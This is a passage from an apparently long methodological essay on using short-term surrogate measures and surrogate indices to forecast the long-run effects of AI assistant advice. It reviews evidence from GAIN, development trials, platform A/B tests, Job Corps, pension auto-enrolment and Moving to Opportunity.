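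With only one quarter of data, the same three months available to the developer in the retraining example, the index found about a sixth of the true effect. The programme's effect on employment had not yet built up, and having a job in the first quarter was a weak predictor of employment over the next nine years. The early estimates were still rising, from 1.1 points to 3.3 and then 4.2, so an analyst would have had reason to wait for more data. With six to 24 quarters of data, the index stayed close to 6.5 points, but the 2019 analysts already knew the true effect when they chose six quarters as sufficient.

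### How demanding the test was

The test was easier than most real uses would be. All four counties were in the same state, took part in the same trial and used the same records. They did differ in ethnic make-up and earlier employment, and Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find while the others put more weight on training. But many people in the observational sample had been through a version of GAIN, whereas a developer would usually have to rely on a survey of people who had never used the assistant.

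The surrogates also overlapped with the target outcome, as disease-free survival does in cancer trials. Average employment over 36 quarters includes the first six, which contributed about 30% of the total effect on employment, so the index had to forecast only the rest. Subtracting the observed part leaves an implied average effect of about 5.0 points over the remaining 30 quarters, which is still a good forecast of the actual 5.3.

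The earnings result is weak evidence either way because its standard error is $83. The true nine-year effect could plausibly have been anywhere from about $90 to $410 a quarter, a range that includes even the naive forecast of $327.

With all 36 quarters as surrogates, the prediction should equal the actual outcome, so the index should reproduce the experimental result. Instead, the index gives 5.8 points and $211, while the experiment gives 6.4 points and $249. Adjustment for background characteristics may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, it suggests caution about errors of a few tenths of a point, and part of the index's accuracy at six quarters could be luck.

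Because the full data include both treatment and target outcome, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions directly. For surrogacy, they checked whether being in the programme still predicted nine-year employment among Riverside participants with the same surrogates and background. With one quarter of surrogate data, a difference of 5.2 points remained. With six quarters, the remaining difference was 0.4 points for employment (standard error 0.8) and $13 for earnings (standard error $42).

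These non-significant results don't establish that the surrogates are valid, because such a test can miss a real effect that bypasses them. The interval for employment runs from about −1.2 to 2.0 points, so as much as a third of the programme's effect could have bypassed the surrogates. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reused the GAIN data and found that forecasts of how the effect varied between people improved as the number of quarters of early data rose from two to twelve, which is consistent with surrogacy failing badly when the early record is short.

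The test rejected comparability. Among people with the same background and the same surrogate values over the first six quarters, the employment rate over the nine years was 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than in the other counties (standard error 0.4). With twelve quarters of surrogates, the gap was 1.5 points and even less likely to be due to chance. The paper's text describes this as a violation of surrogacy, apparently by mistake.

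The index did well anyway because a gap of this kind cancels out. If employment in Riverside is 1.1 points lower than predicted in both groups, the difference between the groups is unaffected. A gap that grows with the surrogates would distort the estimated effect, as when an early job leads to steady work in one county but not in another. The published test checks for a uniform gap and could miss this kind. In the 2019 version, the index came out nearly the same whichever county's data the analysts used to fit it, which is somewhat reassuring.

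### How wrong the estimate can be

Athey and colleagues derive formulas for the error that results when each assumption fails. Let p be the share of the experiment's participants who received the treatment, and p(S, X) the share among participants with surrogate values S and background characteristics X.

Suppose comparability holds but surrogacy doesn't. Let D(S, X) be the difference in the average target outcome between treated and untreated participants who have the same surrogates and background. This is the effect that the surrogates miss. Then:

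true effect − estimate = average of D(S, X) × w(S, X)

w(S, X) = p(S, X) × (1 − p(S, X)) / (p × (1 − p))

If the missed effect is never larger than c in either direction, the true effect is within c × (average of w) of the estimate. Athey and colleagues prove that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions.

Now suppose surrogacy holds but comparability doesn't. Let G(S, X) be the average target outcome in the experiment minus the average in the observational sample, for people with the same surrogates and background. Then:

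true effect − estimate = average of G(S, X) × (p(S, X) − p) / (p × (1 − p))

If G is always between −c and c, the true effect lies within c × (average of |p(S, X) − p|) / (p × (1 − p)) of the estimate. When both assumptions fail, the two errors add up.

Both errors depend on how much the treatment changes the surrogates, but in opposite ways. Suppose half the participants get the assistant and the only surrogate is enrolment on a course. If the assistant raises enrolment from 20% to 24%, then 54.5% of the people who enrol had the assistant, and so did 48.7% of those who don't. Both shares are close to one half, so knowing whether someone enrolled barely helps to predict whether they had the assistant.

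| Effect on enrolment | Weight on an effect the surrogate misses | Largest weight on a comparability gap |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 24% | 0.998 | 0.08 |
| From 20% to 80% | 0.64 | 1.20 |

When the assistant barely changes enrolment, almost all of any effect not captured by enrolment becomes error in the estimate. A comparability gap of the same size adds little error in pounds, because the method uses the survey only to convert changes in enrolment into money, and there is little change to convert. The error can still be large relative to the true effect. If a course is worth half as much to the assistant's users as to people in the survey, the estimate will be double the true effect.

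A conversation will usually change people's early answers only slightly, and the difference between two versions of an assistant will be even smaller, so advice is a case in which missed effects matter most. In the 2019 version, the weight for a linear model simplifies to 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in who got the treatment that the surrogates explain. If the three surrogates in the retraining example explain 2% of that variation, the weight is 0.98.

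Suppose the assistant also steers people towards an occupation that is about to shrink, which costs them an average of £500 a year by the fifth year but has no effect on the three-month measures. The developer will then forecast a gain of £260 when the true effect is a loss of £230, an error of £490. If nobody in the survey had used the assistant, comparability would fail as well, and the error would be the full £500.

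A loss of £265 a year that the short-term measures missed would cancel the forecast gain. That is less than 1% of average earnings, and it is hard to see what evidence at three months could rule it out. The bound is useful mainly because a developer who uses it has to state how large a missed effect they are willing to rule out by assumption.

Without such a limit, the data rule out very little. If the target outcome can take any value, any treatment effect is possible. In GAIN, the effect is limited because employment can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. With six quarters of data and no surrogacy assumption, the effect on employment could have been anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 percentage points. With surrogacy but no comparability assumption, the range was −7.6 to 19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so neither establishes that the programme raised employment.

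The 2019 version took a middle course by assuming a limit on how much of the variation in nine-year employment the programme could explain. Excluding a zero effect took five quarters of data with a limit of 1%, and 18 quarters with a limit of 5%. The actual figure was 0.66%, but an analyst would have had to guess it from earlier programmes. For AI assistants, there are no earlier five-year trials on which to base that guess.

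### Why the standard errors look so good

With six quarters of data, the index estimated the effect on employment with a standard error of 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year experiment. The abstract reports a 35% reduction, which matches the 2019 calculation, in which the standard error fell from 1.1 to 0.7 points.

The gain comes from ignoring later events. People fall ill, move house and lose jobs for reasons unrelated to the programme, which makes the two groups' actual outcomes noisier but doesn't affect the prediction. If the surrogacy assumption holds, nothing that happens after six quarters adds information about the treatment, so ignoring it reduces noise without losing information. The 2019 version concludes that it would be better to discard the nine-year data.

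If surrogacy fails, the discarded variation includes part of the treatment effect. The standard error doesn't reflect this, because it measures only how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. More data make the estimate of the treatment's effect on the index more precise, but they don't reduce the gap between that effect and the treatment's effect on the target outcome.

In GAIN, for example, the estimated effect on employment using one quarter of data was 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.3, the smallest in the table of results. The implied 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, but the true effect was 6.4. An analyst who chose the number of quarters that gave the most precise estimate would have chosen the worst one.

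In the retraining example, suppose the trial has 10,000 participants, and the standard deviation is £1,500 for predicted earnings and £15,000 for actual earnings. The index then gives an interval of roughly £200 to £320 at three months. Measuring actual earnings after five years would give an interval extending about £590 on either side of the estimate. The developer might well prefer the index's narrower interval, although the true effect in the example is a loss of £230.

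This conflict is inherent in the method because the expression p(S, X) × (1 − p(S, X)), which determines how much of a missed effect enters the error, also appears in the formula for how much precision researchers gain by assuming surrogacy. Athey and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 version that the gains are largest under the same conditions in which a failure of surrogacy does the most harm. They recommend the index for cases where other evidence already makes surrogacy highly credible.

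A routine statistical check may not catch the problem. Chen applied the index to an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, artificially hiding outcomes so that the estimate could be compared with the true effect. The estimate had a bias of about 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A test that compared the index with a more robust estimator detected a problem in 11% of the data splits.

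### A library of indices

To learn something about surrogacy before the target outcome arrives, Athey and colleagues suggest holding back a later surrogate and predicting it from the earlier ones. In Riverside, an index based on six quarters tracked the programme's actual effects on average employment two, three and four years after the start. A developer could similarly use three-month answers to predict an assistant's effect on earnings after one year, then compare the forecast with what happened. A clear miss would be good reason to distrust the five-year forecast, but a hit would be weaker evidence because a harm that begins in the third year would not show up in the first.

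As a longer-term project, Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices. Researchers would go back to experiments that have already run for many years and record the smallest set of early measures that reproduced the long-term effect. If six quarters of employment and earnings were enough for many different job programmes, analysts could use that index to estimate a new programme's long-term effect after 18 months.

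In the 2019 version, the analysts applied the index they had fitted in Riverside to the other three counties. It correctly predicted that the effect on earnings would be largest in Riverside, smallest in Los Angeles and intermediate in Alameda and San Diego. Unlike the result for a single county, this is a first piece of evidence about whether effects on the index track effects on the target outcome, but it consists of four data points, all from one programme.

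A library of this kind would amount to the trial-level validation that medical researchers already demand, with an index in place of a single surrogate. Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, formally combine the two approaches. They calculate the treatment's effect on an index in each trial and examine how well those effects predict the effects on the clinical outcome. The index no longer has to satisfy the surrogacy assumption exactly, because the trials show how well it performs. Under certain conditions, it predicts treatment effects better than any other single number computed from the same surrogates and background characteristics.

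This approach again raises the question of which trials can be grouped together. Stijven and Gilbert, who tested antibody measurements in Covid-19 vaccine trials, warn that their conclusions apply only to trials from the same population, not to vaccines that work differently or to new variants of the virus. A library entry for job programmes would likewise cover an assistant only if its advice affected people's careers in much the same way as those programmes did. Even then, the developer would need 18 months of employment records to use the entry, and would probably have replaced the assistant by the time it had them.

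## How surrogate estimates have compared with long experiments

GAIN was a single programme in one state, but researchers have tested the surrogate index in the same way on other long experiments. They hide the late results, estimate the long-term effect from the early data, and then compare the estimate with the late results. In these tests the index has often got the size of an effect badly wrong, but decisions based on early data have usually matched those based on the late results.

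### Nine long trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index on nine randomised trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The treatments included cash grants, school uniforms, deworming pills and psychotherapy, and the follow-up lasted 5 to 20 years. For each outcome, they measured the actual treatment effect, then estimated the same effect using an index fitted to the control group's records.

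This set-up favours the index because the control group came from the same trial, which makes the comparability assumption about as likely to hold as it can be.

Even so, the index underestimated the actual effects, which averaged 0.105 standard deviations, by about 0.05 on average, or roughly half. Five ways of fitting the index, from a single surrogate to machine learning, all gave average errors between −0.049 and −0.059. With only nine trials, the average error is uncertain, with an interval from about −0.10 to just below zero. Individual errors also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so some estimates were too high.

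Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the surrogates didn't capture some of the ways the treatments worked. If deworming raises adult income through both schooling and social skills, but the early surveys recorded only schooling, the index will leave out part of the benefit.

Missing routes make the index an underestimate only if they are also beneficial. That is a reasonable guess for cash or medicine. But if an assistant raises people's confidence while steering them into debt, and the index misses the debt, the index will be too high. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a lower bound on a treatment's benefits, which would be unsafe for AI advice.

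Missing surrogates are a better-supported explanation than the other one they offer, which is that the model pulls everyone's predicted outcome towards the average. In one example from each trial, the predictions rose by only about 0.12 units for each unit of the actual outcome. But a good model would show the same pattern if it explained 12% of the variation in outcomes, which is about what these models explained on average. Predicting outcomes close to the average for individuals also needn't bias the difference between two groups. Ordinary regression, which doesn't deliberately shrink its predictions, was about as biased as the methods that do.

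Bernard and colleagues found no relation between how well an index predicted people's outcomes and the error in its estimated treatment effect. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. The lack of a relation is possible because an index can predict outcomes very well from things the treatment doesn't change.

Adding background characteristics increased the size of the average error of Bernard and colleagues' preferred method, from −0.050 to −0.064, even though it should have reduced confounding. This is probably because two errors had been partly cancelling out. Children from wealthier homes are more likely to attend both high school and university, so an analyst who ignores wealth will overstate how much high school attendance matters. This overstatement offsets some of the benefit that the surrogates miss. Bernard and colleagues advise against leaving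 out such characteristics on purpose, since the two errors may not be the same size elsewhere.

The type of treatment may matter too. The average error was −0.016 for treatments that were the same for everyone, such as pills or cash, and −0.093 for those that had several parts or varied between people, such as psychotherapy. With only 16 treatments, this difference isn't statistically significant. If it is real, surrogate estimates may be less accurate for AI advice, which varies with every user. It is also unclear from these trials whether errors grow with time. The estimated increase was 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year between the surrogates and the outcome, with a standard error of 0.005.

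Despite this bias, the index's estimates were much more precise than those from the actual late outcomes, with standard errors 52% as large on average. A trial would normally need almost four times as many participants to shrink its standard errors that much.

These figures allow a rough calculation of when the trade is worth making. Let s be the standard error of the estimate from the late outcomes, in standard deviations. For their preferred method, the index's own errors had a typical size of 0.102, apart from sampling error. The two approaches are then equally accurate when:

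s² = 0.102² + (0.52 × s)²

This gives s = 0.12, which a simple trial with two equal groups reaches with about 280 people. In a larger trial, the late outcomes would usually give an estimate closer to the truth than an index would, so the reason to use an index is to get an estimate sooner.

The nine trials may not be typical. Researchers are more likely to pay for a long follow-up when the early results look good and they expect the effects to last, and lasting effects are easier to predict. But the original researchers didn't choose their early measures for use in a surrogate index, so a survey designed for that might give better predictions. The fitting procedure often picked an earlier value of the target outcome, such as income after four years as a surrogate for income after nine. It also often picked an indicator of whether a person's answer was missing, so a developer who runs a three-month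 survey should record who didn't reply.

### Good decisions from inaccurate estimates

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which of two assistants is better. If every estimate were half the true effect, the developer would still choose correctly. But the same estimates would mislead someone who had to weigh the benefit against a cost. If an assistant raises earnings by £500 a year and costs £300 a year to provide, an estimate of £250 would be a reason to drop it.

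Netflix used 200 A/B tests, which are randomised experiments on its users, to check how well a surrogate index serves for decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. The index predicted each user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days of data. Its only surrogates were the early daily values of that same outcome, which makes it a refined autosurrogate. On average, its estimates were neither too high nor too low.

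The researchers then classified each version's effect as significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. They report that the two-week and two-month results agreed about 95% of the time.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the versions had no significant effect after 63 days. An analyst who always answered "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time without ever finding an improvement. The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. The index found no significant effect for about 86.5% of the versions, compared with 79% after 63 days, so the two methods must have disagreed about at least 7.5% of versions and agreed about at most 92.5%.

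The figures for launches are more informative. Using the index, Netflix would have launched 65 of every 100 versions that had a significant gain after 63 days. Alongside those 65, it would have launched about 17 versions without such a gain, though none of them was significantly harmful. Some of these disagreements may come from the 63-day results, which also contain chance error.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for the improvements that two-week tests miss by running more tests. It would need about 53% more experiments, and the shorter tests would let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that the company has plenty of equally good ideas to test, that extra tests cost little, and that the gains add up.

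Netflix's forecasting problem was also much easier than a career adviser's. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, while the first three months make up 5% of five years. If the outcome is earnings in the fifth year, it doesn't include the first three months.

A company can also judge a decision rule by its results. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* describes how Netflix did this with 123 past tests.

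This 2025 paper estimates the total long-term gain that Netflix would have made by following each of several launch rules. A rule based on a new early metric did better than the one based on the existing metric, so Netflix adopted the new metric and has since computed it for 257 tests. Comparing rules this way gets close to what a developer wants to know, but it requires many past experiments similar to the ones the developer plans to run.

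*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used an index to decide who should receive a treatment. *The Boston Globe* wanted to offer discounts to the digital subscribers who would bring in more revenue over the long term if they received one. In an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, some paid $4.99 a week for eight weeks instead of $6.93. This cost the newspaper about $15 per person in those eight weeks, so almost any discount would look like a mistake if judged only by revenue from that period.

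The researchers fitted an index to six months of revenue and reading habits, and used it to choose whom to target. Later they compared this policy with one based on actual long-term revenue and found no statistically significant difference. They could rule out large losses from using the index, but the comparison had little statistical power, according to a review by industry researchers, so a moderate loss was still possible. The index policy also beat one based on short-term measures alone.

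### What online platforms have found

That review, *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem was to predict from one week of data how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users six months later. Sigerson and colleagues note that developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a chatbot.

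Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Microsoft researchers found no experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. By that definition, a real reversal would go uncounted if either result fell short of significance. Effects do change in size. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of playing more or fewer ads could more than double between two months and a year.

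Sigerson and colleagues also list several reversals.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | They came back less often |
| Facebook switched off ranking penalties for clickbait and ad-filled sites | After one month, activity was higher by most measures | After two years, activity was lower |
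| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was up |

All four changes affected the quality or relevance of what people saw, and each time the worse content produced more activity at first. Reversals may therefore be rare among platform changes in general but more common among changes to quality. A new version of an assistant changes the quality of the advice people read, so a low overall rate of reversals on platforms is weak evidence that they would be rare for assistants.

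Participants thought that reversals are overrepresented in published work because surprising results are more interesting. They acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Platforms tend to stop clearly bad changes early and reserve long experiments for the most important changes, so there are few long records of harmful ones. The claim that reversals are rare therefore rests largely on platform employees' experience with data that outsiders can't check.

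The participants also found it hard to improve on a simple autosurrogate, partly because the early value often forms part of the later average, and partly because they judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decisions as the long-term results, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. They expected autosurrogates to do worse for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products, and where increasing short-term revenue reduces later revenue. Retraining involves a similar tradeoff. People who take good advice to retrain earn less at first, so first-month earnings would make that advice look harmful.

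Where possible, the participants preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary records. Pandora's 21-month experiment on how many advertisements listeners heard supports this preference. Researchers compared its results with estimates from observational data, using methods that followed the same people over time and methods that adjusted for many characteristics. The observational estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

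A biased observational index can still be useful. Two organisations told the workshop that treatment effects on their observational indices correlated highly with long-term effects in experiments. Sigerson and colleagues caution that such checks often have too little data to detect a failure.

### Using past experiments to remove confounding

Statisticians have developed ways to relax the index's assumptions. Each needs extra data or a different assumption.

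One method deals with confounders such as ambition, which leads people both to send more job applications and to earn more later. A developer that has already run many experiments with different assistants can compare randomised groups instead of individuals. Because each person's assistant was chosen at random, the groups were equally ambitious on average. If the assistants that raised applications most also raised earnings most, ambition can't be the reason, and the developer can learn how much an additional application raises later earnings. Economists call random assignment an *instrument* when they use it in this way.

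In the earlier example, each application added one unit of earnings, but ambition made it look like two. Past assistants that added one, two and three applications would have raised earnings by one, two and three units, which gives the correct estimate of one unit per application.

Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, set out the conditions under which the method works. The assistants must affect earnings only through the surrogates, or through routes that some other early measure tracks. An extra application must also have about the same effect on earnings, on average, for the people influenced by each assistant. The method therefore can't fix the version of the surrogate paradox in which advice encourages applications from people who gain little from them and discourages applications from people who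 would gain a lot.

The main drawback of learning an index this way is that a developer needs at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates, and usually far more. Few platforms have run enough, even for outcomes only months away.

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, ignored individuals altogether and used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict a treatment's effect on day 55 from its effects up to day 20. For each new experiment, their method finds the past experiments with the most similar early effects and learns the trend from those. This avoids the surrogacy assumption and requires only some of the past experiments to resemble the new one, but a new kind of assistant might have no close match.

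### Splitting samples to remove shared errors

*Correlated measurement error* arises when researchers learn from past experiments, as it does when they pool clinical trials. Chance differences between the groups in an experiment push the estimated effects on confidence and earnings in the same direction.

The size of the bias is easy to calculate if both outcomes are in standard deviations. Let m be the true slope, meaning the extra effect on earnings for each unit of effect on confidence. Let V be the variance of the true effects on confidence across experiments, E the variance of the chance errors, and r the correlation between the errors in the two effects. A simple regression across many experiments then gives:

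estimated slope = (m × V + r × E) / (V + E)

Suppose m is 0.2, r is 0.8, and E is four times V, because most changes to an assistant barely affect confidence. The estimated slope is (0.2 + 3.2) / 5 = 0.68, more than three times the true value. Putting 100 times as many people in each experiment lowers the estimate to 0.22, but running more experiments of the same size doesn't help, since each new one has the same kind of error.

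Analysts can also split each experiment's participants at random into two halves. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance errors are independent. The covariance between the estimated effect on confidence in one half and the estimated effect on earnings in the other is therefore m × V. The covariance between the estimated effects on confidence in the two halves is V, so dividing the first covariance by the second gives m.

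Without the division, regressing one half's earnings effects on the other half's confidence effects would give a slope of about 0.02, because errors in the confidence effects would bias it towards zero.

Bibaut and colleagues prove that a version of this method with several splits works even when each experiment is small, provided there are enough experiments and their effects aren't too weak. They tested it on simulated data, with 45 to 2,000 groups of 100 people. However, the method makes estimates less precise. If the assistants hardly differ in their effects on confidence, V is close to zero, and dividing by a noisy estimate of it can give almost any answer.

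Anyone with data on individuals can check how serious the problem is by randomly reshuffling who counts as treated in each experiment and repeating the analysis, as Sigerson and colleagues describe. The reshuffled experiments have no true effects, so any relation that remains comes from shared errors.

### Using two proxies for an unmeasured confounder

A developer without a collection of past experiments might still have indirect measures of ambition. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) shows how to use two of them.

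Suppose again that earnings equal applications plus ambition, and that applications also vary for other reasons, such as spare time. Before the conversation, people fill in a questionnaire that measures ambition with some random error. The formula "applications + questionnaire score" then gives the right average earnings at every level of ambition, because the errors average out. In a randomised trial, the average score is the same in both groups, so the difference in their average predicted earnings equals the effect on applications.

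An ordinary regression wouldn't find this formula because the score is a noisy measure of ambition. The regression would give the score too little weight and attribute some of ambition's effect to applications. The proximal method finds the right weights by using a second measure of ambition, whose errors are unrelated to the score's. It finds a formula whose average prediction matches average earnings among people with each combination of applications and the second measure.

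Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the data from its randomised trial in two, hiding the late outcomes in one part and the treatment in the other. The surrogates were earnings and employment in the second and third years, and the target outcomes were the same measures in the fourth.

| Method | Effect on weekly earnings (standard error) | Effect on share of weeks employed, in points (standard error) |
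|---|---|---|
| Actual trial result | $15.30 (5.49) | 2.87 (1.14) |
| Standard index | $7.05 (3.70) | 0.80 (0.67) |
| Standard index with both proxies as ordinary characteristics | $7.30 (3.69) | 0.84 (0.67) |
| Proximal index | $16.43 (7.92) | 3.50 (1.96) |

The standard index's estimate was less than half of the effect on earnings, even though it predicted only one year ahead. Hung and Chen's explanation applies directly to retraining. Trainees earn less at first because they are studying. In ordinary records, low early earnings are mostly a sign of poor prospects, so the index underestimates trainees' later earnings.

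The proximal estimates are much closer but imprecise. The standard error for earnings is more than twice that of the standard index, and the interval runs from about $1 to $32. Precision was one of the main reasons to use an index, but here the proximal version is less precise than the trial.

The method also needs two proxies. The first must not influence the surrogates, and the second may influence later earnings only through the surrogates. Hung and Chen's first proxy was a high-school equivalency certificate, and their second was having English as a mother tongue. But employers may prefer applicants with a certificate, in which case the certificate would affect early earnings directly.

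The method also doesn't allow for effects that bypass the surrogates, such as skills that don't raise pay until the fourth year. Hung and Chen checked for these by testing whether the programme still predicted earnings among people with the same surrogate values. The remaining difference was $8.60 before they used the proxies to adjust for confounding and −$0.13 afterwards. The adjusted estimate has a standard error of $9.47, so the data are still compatible with a difference of $8.60.

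### When people keep using the assistant

The surrogacy assumption is most plausible for a treatment that ends before researchers measure the surrogates. Many people will keep using an assistant after the three-month survey, so two people who gave identical answers may have different long-term outcomes because only one is still getting advice.

Suppose nobody in a trial has a job at the start. Each month, 10% of people without a job find one, and 5% of people with a job lose it. An assistant raises the monthly rate of finding a job to 12% for as long as people use it. After three months, 30.2% of users and 25.7% of non-users have jobs, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. After five years of continued use, the figures are 70.6% and 66.7%, a difference of 3.9 points.

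An index fitted to people who never had the assistant would miss this and forecast an effect of about zero. Among those people, having a job at three months makes almost no difference to the chance of having one five years later, since nearly everyone has moved in or out of work several times by then.

Longitudinal methods instead estimate how the treatment changes what happens from one period to the next, then apply that estimate repeatedly. Hartog and colleagues describe one by Tran and colleagues, which treats an experiment as a *Markov decision process*, in which a person's next state depends only on their current state and whether they are receiving the treatment. In the example, three months of data would be enough to estimate the monthly rates of finding and losing jobs, and the analyst would then apply those rates 60 times.

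The forecast depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the recorded state includes everything relevant about a person's past, so that someone who has just lost a job has the same prospects as someone who has been out of work for a year. The second is that the monthly effects stay constant. If the assistant helps people find work only during the first year, perhaps because it runs out of useful suggestions, the forecast of 3.9 points will be far too high.

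For AI assistants, the treatment also changes over time. Platforms have the same problem when they update a feature repeatedly during a long experiment, and Sigerson and colleagues list it as an open problem. The result reflects a sequence of versions, and researchers have no established way yet to isolate the effect of the latest one. A developer who applied this month's rates 60 times would be forecasting the effect of using one version for five years, but hardly anyone will use the same version for that long.

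## Jobs, schooling, saving and counselling: early results that misled

Governments, employers, teachers and charities also try to help people make better decisions, and researchers have followed some of these efforts for decades. In five well-known cases, the early results were misleading. These cases are well known because their early and late results disagreed, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. But they help explain why it happens, and they resemble advice about work, money or family life more closely than drug trials do.

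### Gains that fade as others catch up

In GAIN, California's job programme, Riverside County favoured taking any available job, while the other counties put more weight on training. The user in the retraining example faces much the same choice.

For the first few years, taking any job looked like better advice than training. Hotz, Imbens and Klerman confirmed in *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN* (an early version of an article published in 2006) that work-first programmes did better at the start, but found that their advantage over training programmes disappeared in later years.

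This comparison is weaker than an ordinary randomised trial because nobody randomly assigned people to Riverside or Los Angeles. Hotz and colleagues had to adjust for differences between the counties' populations, and any difference they couldn't measure might have biased the comparison towards either work or training.

Riverside's own trial doesn't have this problem. The running averages that Athey and colleagues published let readers calculate how far the benefit had faded by each three-year period.

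| Years after assignment | Effect on employment, in percentage points | Effect on earnings per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10.8 | $354 |
| 4 to 6 | 6.2 | $290 |
| 7 to 9 | 2.2 | $103 |

The estimated effects in the last three years are probably too imprecise to distinguish from zero. We also can't tell from the averages whether people in the control group found jobs on their own or people in the programme lost theirs.

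Riverside's advice wasn't necessarily bad. People in the programme earned about $9,000 more than the control group over the nine years, and nearly half of that came in the first three. Someone with rent to pay might sensibly prefer money now to a higher wage later. The surrogate index accurately forecast the nine-year average, but nobody could have told from that forecast that most of the benefit would be gone by the end. Developers might therefore choose different assistants depending on whether they compare users' total earnings over five years or only their earnings in the fifth year.

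Pensions provide a clearer example of catching up. Under automatic enrolment, an employer signs new workers up to a pension plan at a preset contribution rate, and anyone who doesn't want to save has to opt out. This steers people towards a choice much as a recommendation does, though it isn't advice in the ordinary sense.

In slides from 2019, Choukhmane put participation in workplace retirement saving plans after one year at about 50% when workers had to sign up themselves and over 90% when their employer enrolled them. But participation after a year is only a surrogate for how much people have saved by the time they retire.

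Suppose two people start jobs on the same salary. The first worker's employer enrols her at 3% of pay, and she keeps that rate for five years. The second worker has to sign up himself. He does nothing for two years, then contributes 5% for three. After one year, only the first worker is saving, but after five years each has put aside 15% of a year's pay, ignoring investment returns.

*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found a similar pattern in data from more than 100 American pension plans and a representative British survey. Automatic enrolment had greatly increased participation and contributions after 12 months, but by 36 months the gains had shrunk and the average increase in saving was modest. According to an earlier summary by Choukhmane, people whose employers had enrolled them saved less later on, while people who had not been enrolled could make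 up for it by contributing more.

Participation among workers who are not enrolled automatically also catches up. A graph in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, published by NBER, shows participation among workers hired before and after automatic enrolment began. By the second month, about 95% of those enrolled automatically were participating, compared with about 55% of those hired earlier. By the twentieth month, participation among the earlier group had risen to 80%.

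Choukhmane estimates that people stay at the default because they would find changing it about as bad as losing $250. Earlier estimates were in the thousands of dollars. The lower estimate makes sense if people know they can save more later, because they then lose little by delaying the decision. Much of the gap after one year would then come from differences in when people start saving.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) emphasise that enrolled workers often change jobs, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and that many withdraw a large part of their savings when they leave. They use nine natural experiments, which compare workers under different company policies that researchers did not assign. They estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income. Automatically increasing contributions over time adds only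 another 0.2%, partly because many people opt out of the increases.

Participation rates could mislead a forecaster about saving. As a rough calculation, if automatic enrolment gets 40 more people in every 100 to save 3% of their pay, and nothing else changes, average saving rises by 1.2% of pay. That is twice what Choi and colleagues estimated, although the two figures come from different plans.

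No study has yet followed workers through a whole career under automatic enrolment, so the evidence that early results overstated its benefits is partly a forecast. A 2019 draft by Choukhmane fitted a model of lifetime saving to 34 American plans and predicted a negligible long-term effect on wealth, except among people with the lowest lifetime earnings. The model also predicted behaviour well in 86 other plans and in British data, which is good evidence that it is accurate for the first few years of saving but weaker evidence for the forty years after that.

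The exception for low earners matters. In the 2025 paper, automatic enrolment significantly reduces inequality in savings. If the aim is to help people who would otherwise retire with almost nothing, it may be worthwhile even if it barely changes average wealth. Similarly, an assistant that reminds people to save might lead most of them only to save sooner than they would have anyway, but make a lasting difference to a few. A count of new savings accounts at three months would not distinguish these two groups.

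### Benefits that arrive late

The early economic results of Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment, were too pessimistic. Between 1994 and 1998, the federal housing department held a lottery among about 4,600 poor families in public housing in five large cities. Some won help finding a home in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate below 10%, and a rent voucher they could use only in such a neighbourhood. Others won an ordinary housing voucher, and a control group won neither.

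Researchers followed the families for 10 to 15 years. Adults who had been offered the restricted voucher had better mental health, and better physical health on some measures, but they earned no more than the control group and their children's test scores had not improved. Anyone who judged the programme by its economic results would have concluded that it had failed.

*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax records to find out how the children were doing as adults. For those whose families had used the restricted voucher to move before they turned 13, the move raised annual earnings in their mid-twenties by $3,477, or 31% of the control group's average of $11,270. They were also more likely to have gone to college. Children who were already teenagers when they moved did slightly worse than the control group, if anything.

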